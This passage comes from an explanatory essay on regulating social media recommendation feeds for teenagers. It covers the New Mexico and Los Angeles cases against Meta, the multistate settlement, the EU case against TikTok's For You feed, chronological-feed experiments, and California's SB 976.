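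The best-known of the new rules limits everyone under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or an average of three hours a day in a 30-day month. According to Meta's data, the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on the site. That comes to 145 hours a month, so the limit would cut their use by more than a third. But American teenagers average only about an hour a day on Instagram, so most would never reach the limit. A monthly limit also wouldn't stop a teenager from scrolling until 4 a.m. on a school night.

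Meta must switch off most notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. It must show new teenage users a daily screen for their first 30 days explaining some aspect of safety, including what rabbit holes are and how to reset their recommendations. Another rule directly restricts a recommender by barring Meta from ever suggesting a teenager's account to an adult who is not already connected to it. This removes those accounts before ranking begins and addresses contact between children and predatory adults, the best-documented harm from Meta's recommendations.

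All these rules depend on Meta knowing which users are children. KANW (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws limit what his office can do. One such law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13. Biedscheid concluded that he therefore could not order Meta to ask children for data, even to check their age. Instead, Meta has two years to try to build a model that predicts which users are under 13. If it suspects that an account belongs to a minor but cannot estimate an exact age, it must treat the account as a minor's.

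The order applies only in New Mexico. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* quotes an expert who thinks Meta could identify users there reasonably well from their internet addresses. Meta must report on its compliance twice a year for five years, a period that pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond. Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent monitor, finding the monitor's proposed powers extremely vague.

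### Why the algorithms stayed as they were

The state had also asked for changes to the algorithms. Its expert Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could give well-being more weight, optimise for education, or rely less on "implicit signals", meaning behaviour such as pausing on a video. "Right now it's getting better at showing engaging content," he said of the ranking algorithm, but it could get better at safety goals instead.

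Biedscheid agreed that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops and send users down rabbit holes. Yet in paragraph 173 he granted no relief concerning "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", for three reasons. The state's requests were "vague and aspirational", they would interfere with the business as much as putting the factory in receivership, and they would change how Meta displays content, which would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of speech.

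He also declined to ban autoplay and endless scrolling, although the US Surgeon General had recommended in 2026 that companies remove them. He added that because only Meta was in court, a ban would have put it at a disadvantage to rivals that kept both features. He thought legislators should set such rules for the whole industry.

An order to "optimise for well-being" would be hard to enforce, since Meta would choose how to measure well-being. The state could have fixed the vagueness by asking for a guardrail metric that limited how much any ranking change could increase teenagers' use after midnight. Meta could check that with an ordinary A/B test, and nobody would have to decide which posts were harmful. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court did set a numerical target elsewhere, ordering Meta to improve its detection of new child abuse images by at least 5% over five years.

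The constitutional objection is harder to answer, because even this guardrail would affect which posts teenagers see. The factory comparison also made the objection look stronger than it was. If ranking for engagement causes the harm, as Biedscheid found, changing what the ranking rewards is more like fitting a filter on the factory's chimney than seizing the factory.

### The Los Angeles verdict

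Also in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. The judge had told jurors to disregard the content the woman had watched and consider only how the companies had designed and run their platforms. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

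### Whether a feed can be a defective product

Jurors can follow that instruction only if they can separate a feed from what it delivers, which is almost entirely other people's speech. The plaintiffs argue that anyone who builds an app owes its users a reasonably safe one, whatever people post there. A notification at 2 a.m. can wake a child whether it announces a joke or an insult. A system that suggests children's accounts to strangers can also do harm regardless of what those accounts post.

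Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, thinks design and content cannot be separated in this way. He argues that nobody would be hooked on an Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations if every video showed paint drying. He concludes that the harm must come from the content, and that calling it a design defect is a way around Section 230.

The example shows that the features cannot hold anyone's attention without good content, but they may still keep people watching good content for longer. Suppose a boy watches videos he enjoys for 50 minutes when he has to choose each one and for 90 minutes when the next starts by itself. If the videos showed paint drying, he would leave after a minute with or without autoplay. Autoplay causes the extra 40 minutes, even though it has an effect only when the videos are good.

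This reply works less well for ranking, because a different ranking shows people different posts. If a girl complains that Instagram showed her too many dieting videos, a court has to decide that those videos were bad for her, which is a judgement about speech. She has a better claim if she objects to the goal of the ranking, for instance that Meta ordered her feed at age 14 by how long each post was likely to keep her on Instagram, because the court would not have to condemn any particular post. But she would have to show that a feed with another goal would have harmed her less, and nobody has published an experiment that tests this on teenagers using Instagram.

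She would also face a First Amendment defence. If a recommendation is the company's own expression, as *Anderson* held, it loses the protection of Section 230 but may gain that of the Constitution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Instagram's feed falls between the two, since it ranks mostly by predicted behaviour but also demotes posts that Meta considers objectionable. A company weakens its claim to be exercising editorial judgement when it insists that its feed merely gives people what they engage with.

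Masnick also worries about small sites. Section 230 lets a company have a hopeless case dismissed before it becomes expensive. If plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by calling a feature defective, a small forum might run out of money before it wins. Most sites, unlike Meta, could not afford a seven-week jury trial. Courts could reduce this risk by requiring plaintiffs to say at the outset which feature harmed them and how it would have done so regardless of what the posts contained.

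Design claims can also reach features that protect people. New Mexico asked for a ban on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, because it can hide abuse. Biedscheid refused to ban it on Facebook, citing its benefits and the small number of teenagers there. Meta had already dropped it on Instagram, and he ordered the company to keep it off there for the five years.

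### The settlement with 47 states

A federal trial of four states' claims against Meta opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with the District of Columbia, three territories and every state except New Mexico, Texas and Florida. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, 2026). It will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026).

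The table compares the New Mexico order with the terms listed in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

| For users under 18 | New Mexico judgment | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night-time block | None | Midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts it |
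| Notifications | Mostly off at night and in school hours | Off by default at night and in school hours |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden |
| Cosmetic surgery filters | No order | Banned |
| Feed | No change to the algorithms | Option of a non-personalised feed |
| User reports | Human review of child exploitation reports within 48 hours | Response to 90% of reports of harmful content within six hours |
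| Oversight | Meta reports to the court | Independent auditor |

The settlement sets the stricter of the two time limits, at 60 hours in a 30-day month. When teenagers reach it, everything except direct messages and settings stops working, according to IAPP's *Getting to yes on safe social media for teens*. Minnesota's list adds compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes.

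None of these terms changes a weight in the default ranking score. Teenagers who choose the non-personalised feed will not have their posts ranked by that score, but everyone else will. Meta also agreed to maintain and improve its controls on harmful content. This could lead it to filter or demote more posts, but it can do that without giving predicted engagement less weight. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said that the deal relies too much on parents and does not confront "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving". Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that it also leaves endless scrolling in place.

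When the attorneys general announced the deal, they said it was subject to court approval. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the court entered the judgment the same day, 26 August. California's attorney general promised that the changes would arrive within months, and Meta has a year to build a system that tells children, teenagers and adults apart. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

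The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Most of its recommendations will not be binding, but if it finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. An audit could catch a failure like the one that left Facebook's demotions broken for months. However, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents would not learn from the audits how well the safeguards worked.

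Others object that the states obtained by agreement what they could not have imposed by law. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists this among the criticisms, along with "regulatory capture via litigation". A company can give up its own rights in a settlement, but the teenagers who lose access at midnight did not sign this one, and they have an interest in free speech too. Parents can lift the block, which weakens this objection for families who agree about it but does little for a teenager whose parents refuse.

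### What payments and time limits do to the incentive

Spread over ten years, the guaranteed payment is about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. Investors had also taken the New Mexico ruling calmly. *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) reports that the shares fell by half a percent.

The payment is fixed, and that matters more than its size. Meta owes the same amount whether its next ranking model increases or reduces the time teenagers spend online. A charge for every hour teenagers spent on Instagram after midnight would give Meta a financial reason to favor the model with less late-night use each time engineers compared two. A fixed payment can still deter a company that expects to be sued again, and James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, thinks the prospect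 of paying "real money" made Meta settle. With so many private suits pending, Meta has reason to avoid creating more evidence against itself. It could do that by making the feed safer, or by doing less research on whether the feed is harmful.

A time limit affects Meta's incentive only for people who reach it. Suppose a new ranking model would raise one teenager's use from 60 minutes a day to 80, and another's from 150 to 180. Under a two-hour limit, Meta still gains 20 minutes from the first but nothing from the second, who stops at 120 minutes with either model. The limit therefore removes the reward for keeping the heaviest users on longer, and they are the most likely to be harmed. The reward is unchanged for a typical teenager, and Meta can still profit from making each permitted minute more engaging, since people may then see or click on more adverts. The same ranking also serves adults,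 who have no limit.

Teenagers who run out of time on Instagram may move to TikTok or YouTube, as adults did when researchers paid them to leave. The settlement tries to address this with stricter terms that apply if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat become bound by equivalent rules, through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. Meta's daily limit would then fall to one hour, and its night-time block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta would also have to pay the remaining $5 billion or so. Within hours, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to join, which makes sense even at that price if the alternative is losing teenagers to them. The stricter terms could lapse if a new app attracted at least five million teenagers for half an hour a day over four months.

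A one-hour limit is so close to teenagers' average use of Instagram that a more engaging feed would not gain Meta any extra time from a large share of them. It would become more useful for Meta to measure how satisfied they are with the hour.

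## The European case against TikTok's For You feed

Judge Biedscheid declined to order any change to Meta's algorithms, but the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, wants TikTok to change how it ranks videos. On 6 November 2026, the Commission accused TikTok of breaking EU law with its For You feed, the continuous stream of personalised videos at the centre of the app. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more and more of whatever a user interacts with, even content about sadness or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials told reporters that they knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere. The accusation is preliminary, and TikTok rejects it.

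### The duty to assess risks and reduce them

The Commission is relying on the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It designated TikTok as such a platform on 25 April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026).

Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including any from the design of their recommender systems. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, list four categories: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate, elections and security, and harm to public health and minors. The last category includes mental well-being. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform has identified.

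The Act neither bans nor defines addictive design, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out. The Commission therefore has to show that TikTok assessed a risk badly or did too little about it. It does not have to show how many cases of depression TikTok caused, which took up much of the New Mexico trial. A platform could break Article 34 by failing to examine a serious risk, even if nobody could prove that its feed had made a particular person ill.

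The Digital Services Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Dittmer (2026) complains in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that platforms write their own risk reports, and that regulators then have to prove non-compliance without clear enough standards. The Act gives users a right to a feed without profiling, but the dispute with TikTok is about the default feed.

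### Three sets of preliminary findings

The Commission opened its investigation on 19 February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. By early December, it had not made a final decision on any of them.

| Date | What the Commission alleges | What it wants TikTok to do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations are addictive | Disable endless scrolling over time, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender |
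| July 2026 | TikTok fails to ensure safe accounts for minors | Shield teenagers' accounts more strictly |
| November 2026 | TikTok neither properly assessed the risk of rabbit holes nor reduced it effectively | Give more weight to stated preferences, stop relying on viewing time, improve user controls and test the system regularly |

In February, the European Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It found TikTok's screen-time tools "easy to dismiss", according to Slaughter and May. It also doubted that parental controls would work, because parents need time and skill to set them up. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

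Documents from American lawsuits give some support to the Commission's case on screen-time tools. Chapman and Steinberg cite an internal message in which TikTok's head of research and development said the company could accept a 5% drop in time spent when it offered these tools to groups such as minors and excessive users. This limit was a guardrail metric, but it protected engagement rather than users. A tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day on TikTok, and a 5% cut would reduce four hours to about three hours and 50 minutes. The documents are limited evidence because they mostly support the plaintiffs' arguments and some are several years old.

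The July findings concern the protection of minors. They are part of the same open case, according to *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

For the November findings, investigators obtained internal documents, studied roughly 20,000 videos, and consulted mental health professionals and specialists in how such systems are designed. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and cited trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". Martin reports that the investigators found TikTok's method of varying the feed ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. According to Ströbele Romero, a Commission spokesman named harms including anxiety, low self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders.

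TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker applies this limit to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. With sales of $186 billion, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

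A fine that large is unlikely. Ströbele Romero reports that the Commission aims to fix the problem, has described TikTok as cooperative so far, and has imposed much lower fines in the past. The case may also end in a negotiated agreement. In May 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's advertising records. TikTok then offered binding commitments that addressed all the concerns, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, and the Commission accepted them that December. The Act sets no deadline for the rabbit-hole case.

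### Ranking without viewing time

The most far-reaching change the Commission wants is for TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's reasoning that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over users' choice to see less of something.

A simplified score shows how that could happen. Suppose a dieting video gets 0.8 for the time a user will probably spend watching it and loses 0.3 because she has tapped "not interested" on similar videos. Its total of 0.5 still ranks above a cookery video that gets 0.4 for viewing time and has no penalty. If viewing time didn't count, the dieting video would score −0.3 and the cookery video 0, so her feedback would put the cookery video first.

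TikTok could rank videos in the same order by keeping viewing time and raising the penalty above 0.4. That would be a smaller change and would keep a signal that people produce constantly and without effort. But the Commission's proposal would protect people who never tap anything. Someone may watch a distressing video to the end because she cannot look away, and a system that ranks by viewing time will show her more videos like it.

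Stated preferences have a weakness too. The user with an eating disorder in Stray and colleagues' example had asked for dieting videos, so a feed that followed her instructions would still fill up with them. Unless TikTok dropped likes as a signal, they would also keep shaping the feed, and the Commission objects to how the system treats likes on potentially triggering videos. TikTok would therefore still need some limit on repetition.

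### "Concentrated Content"

TikTok already has such a limit, which it describes in its 2025 risk assessment. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) discusses the assessment in detail. TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for material that people see repeatedly because the system matches recommendations to their interests and past engagement. It acknowledges that this can narrow what they see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video complies with its rules. It also accepts that recommender systems may keep people on the app for longer. TikTok and the Commission therefore agree that the risk exists, but disagree about whether TikTok examined it properly and did enough about it.

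TikTok places Concentrated Content in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges. For adults, it says risks may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". TikTok thereby attributes the risks to users' behaviour, although Article 34 requires it to consider how its own design contributes.

The company rates the whole category at once:

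| Rating | Result |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-High |
| Risk after safeguards | Medium |

These ratings combine minors with adults and cover all the risks in the category together, so nobody can tell which risk the safeguards reduced. For example, if restrictions on night-time notifications made extended use less likely, the overall rating might fall to Medium even if the risk of rabbit holes stayed the same. Isola also found little information on what TikTok shows people after they watch a first video on a sensitive theme, such as how often similar videos follow and whether they become more extreme.

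The main safeguard against Concentrated Content is a set of "dispersion models", meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on themes that are acceptable once but may be harmful in quantity. Chapman and Steinberg list some of these themes, including borderline extreme dieting and fitness, and "mental health narratives". TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows, saying only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a fifth dieting video in a row would be within the limit.

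### How permitted videos can add up to harm

Suppose a 15-year-old watches 200 videos a day. In her first week, 4% of them, or eight a day, are about food or bodies. She watches one called "what I eat in a day" to the end because she likes the recipe. The system shows her a few more like it, and then calorie counts, workouts for a flat stomach and before-and-after photographs. By the fourth week, videos about food or bodies make up 40% of her feed, or 80 a day.

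A moderator could check all 80 videos and find nothing to remove. No one in them recommends starving, and many viewers would find any single video useful or dull. But the girl now spends much of her time comparing her body and her meals with other people's. If she was already worried about her weight, the repetition could make her more worried.

TikTok's evidence for its Medium rating includes the number of videos it has removed. Between July 2024 and March 2025, it removed 20,766 user-reported videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. In the example, TikTok would remove no videos in either the first week or the fourth, even though the girl's exposure had risen tenfold. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that moderators are supposed to leave up, so counting removals cannot show whether it works.

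Removal counts are hard to interpret even for forbidden videos. A higher number might mean that moderation improved, users reported more videos, or people uploaded more harmful ones.

TikTok's figures on its user controls have a similar problem. In March 2025, 2,619,937 people in the EU were filtering out hashtags or keywords. These rules apply to TikTok only if it has at least 45 million users in the EU, so at most about 6% of its users there were using the filters. The figure also doesn't show whether the filters reduced how much of the unwanted content those people saw.

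### Tests from outside

Amnesty International, a human rights organisation, published studies of the For You feed in 2023 and 2025. Dittmer, who describes the studies as her own organisation's work, reports that the feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health into depressive and suicidal content. In some cases, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some expressing suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Amnesty also interviewed young people and bereaved parents, who said that the feed had worsened teenagers' struggles with depression and self-harm. Dittmer cites the Molly Rose Foundation, which warned that risks to children on TikTok had increased between 2023 and 2025. TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and pointed to its rules and user tools.

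The Amnesty result shows that the feed can quickly lead an account to suicidal content. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to run many accounts and report what proportion reached such content, as Haroon and colleagues did on YouTube.

Even a large test with automated accounts would have limits. A program that watches every sad video to the end and skips everything else gives the system an unusually clear signal. A sad teenager probably also watches football and her friends' dances, which would make her feed narrow more slowly. The test might therefore exaggerate the risk to a typical user but be fairly accurate for someone so distressed that she watches little besides sad videos. It could also underestimate the risk, because TikTok can learn much more about a person over two years than about an account created an hour ago. The test also couldn't show how the videos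 affect people, because a program has no mood to measure.

The Commission had evidence that outsiders lack, including TikTok's internal data. Its officials said they did not need the exact algorithm, presumably because they could observe what the feed recommended. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for the tests. Independent researchers cannot yet judge how strong the evidence is, though TikTok can challenge what is in the file.

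Researchers could learn more from the feeds of real people who agreed to share them. They could count how many users had a feed like the girl's and ask those users how they felt. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's system for giving researchers access to data did not work properly either.

### Evidence that dispersion works

Isola argues that TikTok should measure outcomes, meaning how often and for how long people receive runs of recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive. TikTok could count sequences in users' feeds, but a measure based only on consecutive videos about the same theme would be too easy to satisfy. Even if TikTok never showed two dieting videos in a row, half the feed could still be about dieting. If its system classed dieting, workouts and body transformations as separate themes, those three could fill the whole feed without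 any theme appearing twice in a row. A useful measure would therefore include each theme's share of the feed as well as the length of runs, and clinicians would help decide which themes belong together.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose that dieting videos make up 1% of the feed for 980 out of 1,000 teenagers, and 60% for the other 20. The average is 2.18%. If dispersion cuts the share to 0.2% for the 980 and does nothing for the 20, the average falls by more than a third, to about 1.4%, but the teenagers most at risk still see as many dieting videos as before. TikTok should report how many people exceed a limit, such as ten dieting videos in any 50, with separate figures for minors.

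The strongest evidence would come from comparing users who have the safeguard with randomly chosen users who don't, and TikTok seems to have been able to do this. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had left a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. That group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, at 16, after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the safeguard would have saved him, but comparing the two groups could show whether it made such streams shorter or rarer. That would be far more relevant to Article 35 than the number of videos removed.

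A control group can be justified when a company does not know whether a safeguard works, but it needn't be so large. Suppose 2% of users without dispersion exceed the limit on dieting videos, and TikTok wants to know whether dispersion lowers this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 11,000 people in each group by the usual rule. A tenth of the users on a platform with hundreds of millions is thousands of times more than that. TikTok would need a much larger group to detect an effect on something as rare as suicide, but the possibility of such an effect is the best reason not to withhold the safeguard from so many people.

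Three more checks would strengthen the case. TikTok could count how many similar videos users receive in the day, week and month after tapping "not interested", since the Commission says the effect wears off. It could ask both groups about their mood and body image, because seeing fewer dieting videos would not prove that anyone felt better. It could also choose its limits before looking at the results, and have the figures checked by the independent auditors that the Act already requires.

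### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

Five days after the rabbit-hole findings, the Commission proposed a consumer protection law called the Digital Fairness Act, which it announced in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The law's rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

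Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, which reward people for using an app day after day. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. This would be easier to enforce than Articles 34 and 35. To act against endless scrolling under the existing law, the Commission has to show that TikTok handled a systemic risk badly, whereas under Article 17 it could check whether the switch existed and worked. For widespread infringements, it could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

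The proposal also defines continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that EU consumer law protects from unfair influence. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of how the existing law has developed. The definition matters for free apps because a company that manipulated someone into watching for another hour could break the law even if that person never bought anything.

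The Commission considered requiring companies to switch these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and make services less pleasant to use. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, finds this hard to accept. She notes that 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in a public consultation wanted such features off by default. That figure excludes people who opposed any action, so support among all respondents may have been lower. She also worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence against accusations of manipulation.

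Letting users turn off autoplay would not change how TikTok ranks videos. A teenager whose feed is full of dieting videos would still get them after turning autoplay off, but would have to start each one manually.

Another proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, does address ranking. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that it and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in the provisions that create legal duties. According to Martin, the KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying "solely on engagement signals" when choosing what to recommend to children, a rule that officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired. Much would depend on how regulators read "solely". On a literal reading, a platform could comply by giving engagement 99% of the weight in its ranking score and survey answers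 1%, which would hardly change the 15-year-old's feed.

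## Feeds that users can adjust or switch off

If each user, or each child's parents, decided how a feed should rank videos, lawmakers would not have to. The simplest way to offer this choice is a switch that replaces the engagement ranking with a chronological feed. How much the switch helps depends on whether people can find it and what they see after using it.

### Three months in chronological order

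*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. From 24 September to 23 December, some participants had a chronological feed while other participants kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

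People with the chronological feed spent considerably less time on both platforms, and some used TikTok more. On Facebook, the uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, and they saw more from moderate friends and politically mixed groups. But they also saw 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political attitudes did not differ measurably from those of people with the usual ranking.

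Chronological order favours accounts that post often, and it also suits Facebook badly. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* argues that Facebook needs ranking to work well because its stock of possible posts includes everything from every group and page a person has joined or followed. For similar reasons, Moehring and colleagues reject the idea that platforms must choose between today's feeds and chronological ones.

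The experiment also measured the effects of assigning people a chronological feed. People who choose one for themselves may like it better than those who were assigned it, particularly if they follow a few dozen friends and nobody who posts all day.

### Facebook's emergency changes

In September 2024, five social scientists criticised the study in a letter to *Science*. They pointed out that it had not accounted for a temporary change Facebook made to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, as Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* reports. People with the usual ranking may therefore have seen less misinformation than normal, which would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

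The size of this effect depends on what the ranking normally does. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that untrustworthy sources made up about 2.6% of Facebook feeds in a companion experiment. A 69% rise would bring that share to 4.4%. If the share would have been, hypothetically, 3.4% without the emergency changes, the chronological feed would have raised it by only 29%. The changes came after the election, so they could have affected at most the last 50 of the study's 91 days. Comparing the weeks before and after the changes would show how much they mattered.

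In the study's defence, Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time. Their figures could be accurate for the three months of the study but unrepresentative of an ordinary year.

The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment during the same election, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% and had no measurable effect on attitudes. If a cut that large had no measurable effect, somewhat more of this content in the comparison feed probably wouldn't have had one either. However, a small group of users saw most of this content, and an average across all users could miss an effect on them. The experiment on X also suggests that switching an algorithm off may not reverse its earlier effects.

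### A right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to work out what someone is like. Such a feed need not be chronological, since a platform could presumably show everyone the day's most popular videos. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that Article 27 covers how easily users can reach and change their recommendation options, and that Article 25 prohibits "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people's choices.

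Meta offered a feed without profiling, but the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that the company had hidden it behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to their messages. Facebook and Instagram also went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened the app, and sometimes when they moved between sections, so users had to repeat the choice each time.

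According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bits of Freedom and other groups first complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam, and on 2 October the District Court ruled in its favour. The judge found that users who move to another part of the app are not deciding to give up the feed they chose, and that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue". Meta had to make the option easy to find and keep it on until the user changed it. The Record reports that the company had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 a day.

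Meta argued that the order should lapse after the Dutch elections later that month and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to comply. The court rejected both but later extended the deadline to 31 December. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026.

Meta appealed, then withdrew its objections to the substance of the ruling one working day before the hearing, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026). It continued to dispute the urgency of the case and the deadline. In March, the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days at the original daily rate. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only the Netherlands, and Meta maintains that the European Commission,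 not national courts, should decide such questions.

People spent much less time on Facebook without the ranking, so Meta has a clear financial reason to make the switch hard to find. The court treated the choice of feed as part of the freedom to gather information, so its reasoning did not depend on the other feed being better. People can have that freedom even if switching brings them more dubious news, as it did in 2020.

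### Parental consent in California

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024, requires platforms to get verifiable consent from a parent before showing an "addictive feed" to anyone they know is under 18. The act defines the term as almost any feed that selects or orders users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Even with consent, the limit is an hour a day unless the parent changes it. From January 2027, platforms must also follow state rules for assessing whether a user is a minor.

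A child without consent can still search and can see posts from creators she has expressly asked for, so a chronological feed of followed accounts remains possible. The platform can also keep removing content that breaks its rules.

California's law defines addictive feeds by the data they use, regardless of what their ranking is meant to achieve. A feed that relied on a teenager's survey answers about which videos were worth her time would count as addictive, just like one that relied on her viewing time. The law gives parents no way to allow the first and refuse the second. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms should by default rank for minors' long-term benefit, and use non-personalised feeds only if they know too little about what would benefit them. This rule would treat good recommenders more favourably, but California can check whether a feed uses personal data much more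 easily than whether it benefits anyone in the long term.

### Whether a personalised feed is speech

NetChoice, a trade group that includes Meta and Google, challenged the law first. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left most of it in place in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson. The court said that feeds range from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect the preferences users reveal through their behavior, so each company would have to show where its feed fell in that range. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately.

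On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules on personalised feeds. His decision, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), depends on whether such a feed expresses anything. The companies said it expresses roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that the companies leave the important part of that message to an algorithm, which fills it in from the user's behaviour. If Instagram shows someone a series of cat videos, nobody at Meta has decided that cats are good. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

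He contrasted this with content moderation, which the Supreme Court had treated as expression in *Moody*. When a company bans hate speech, people at the company have themselves judged that hate speech is bad.

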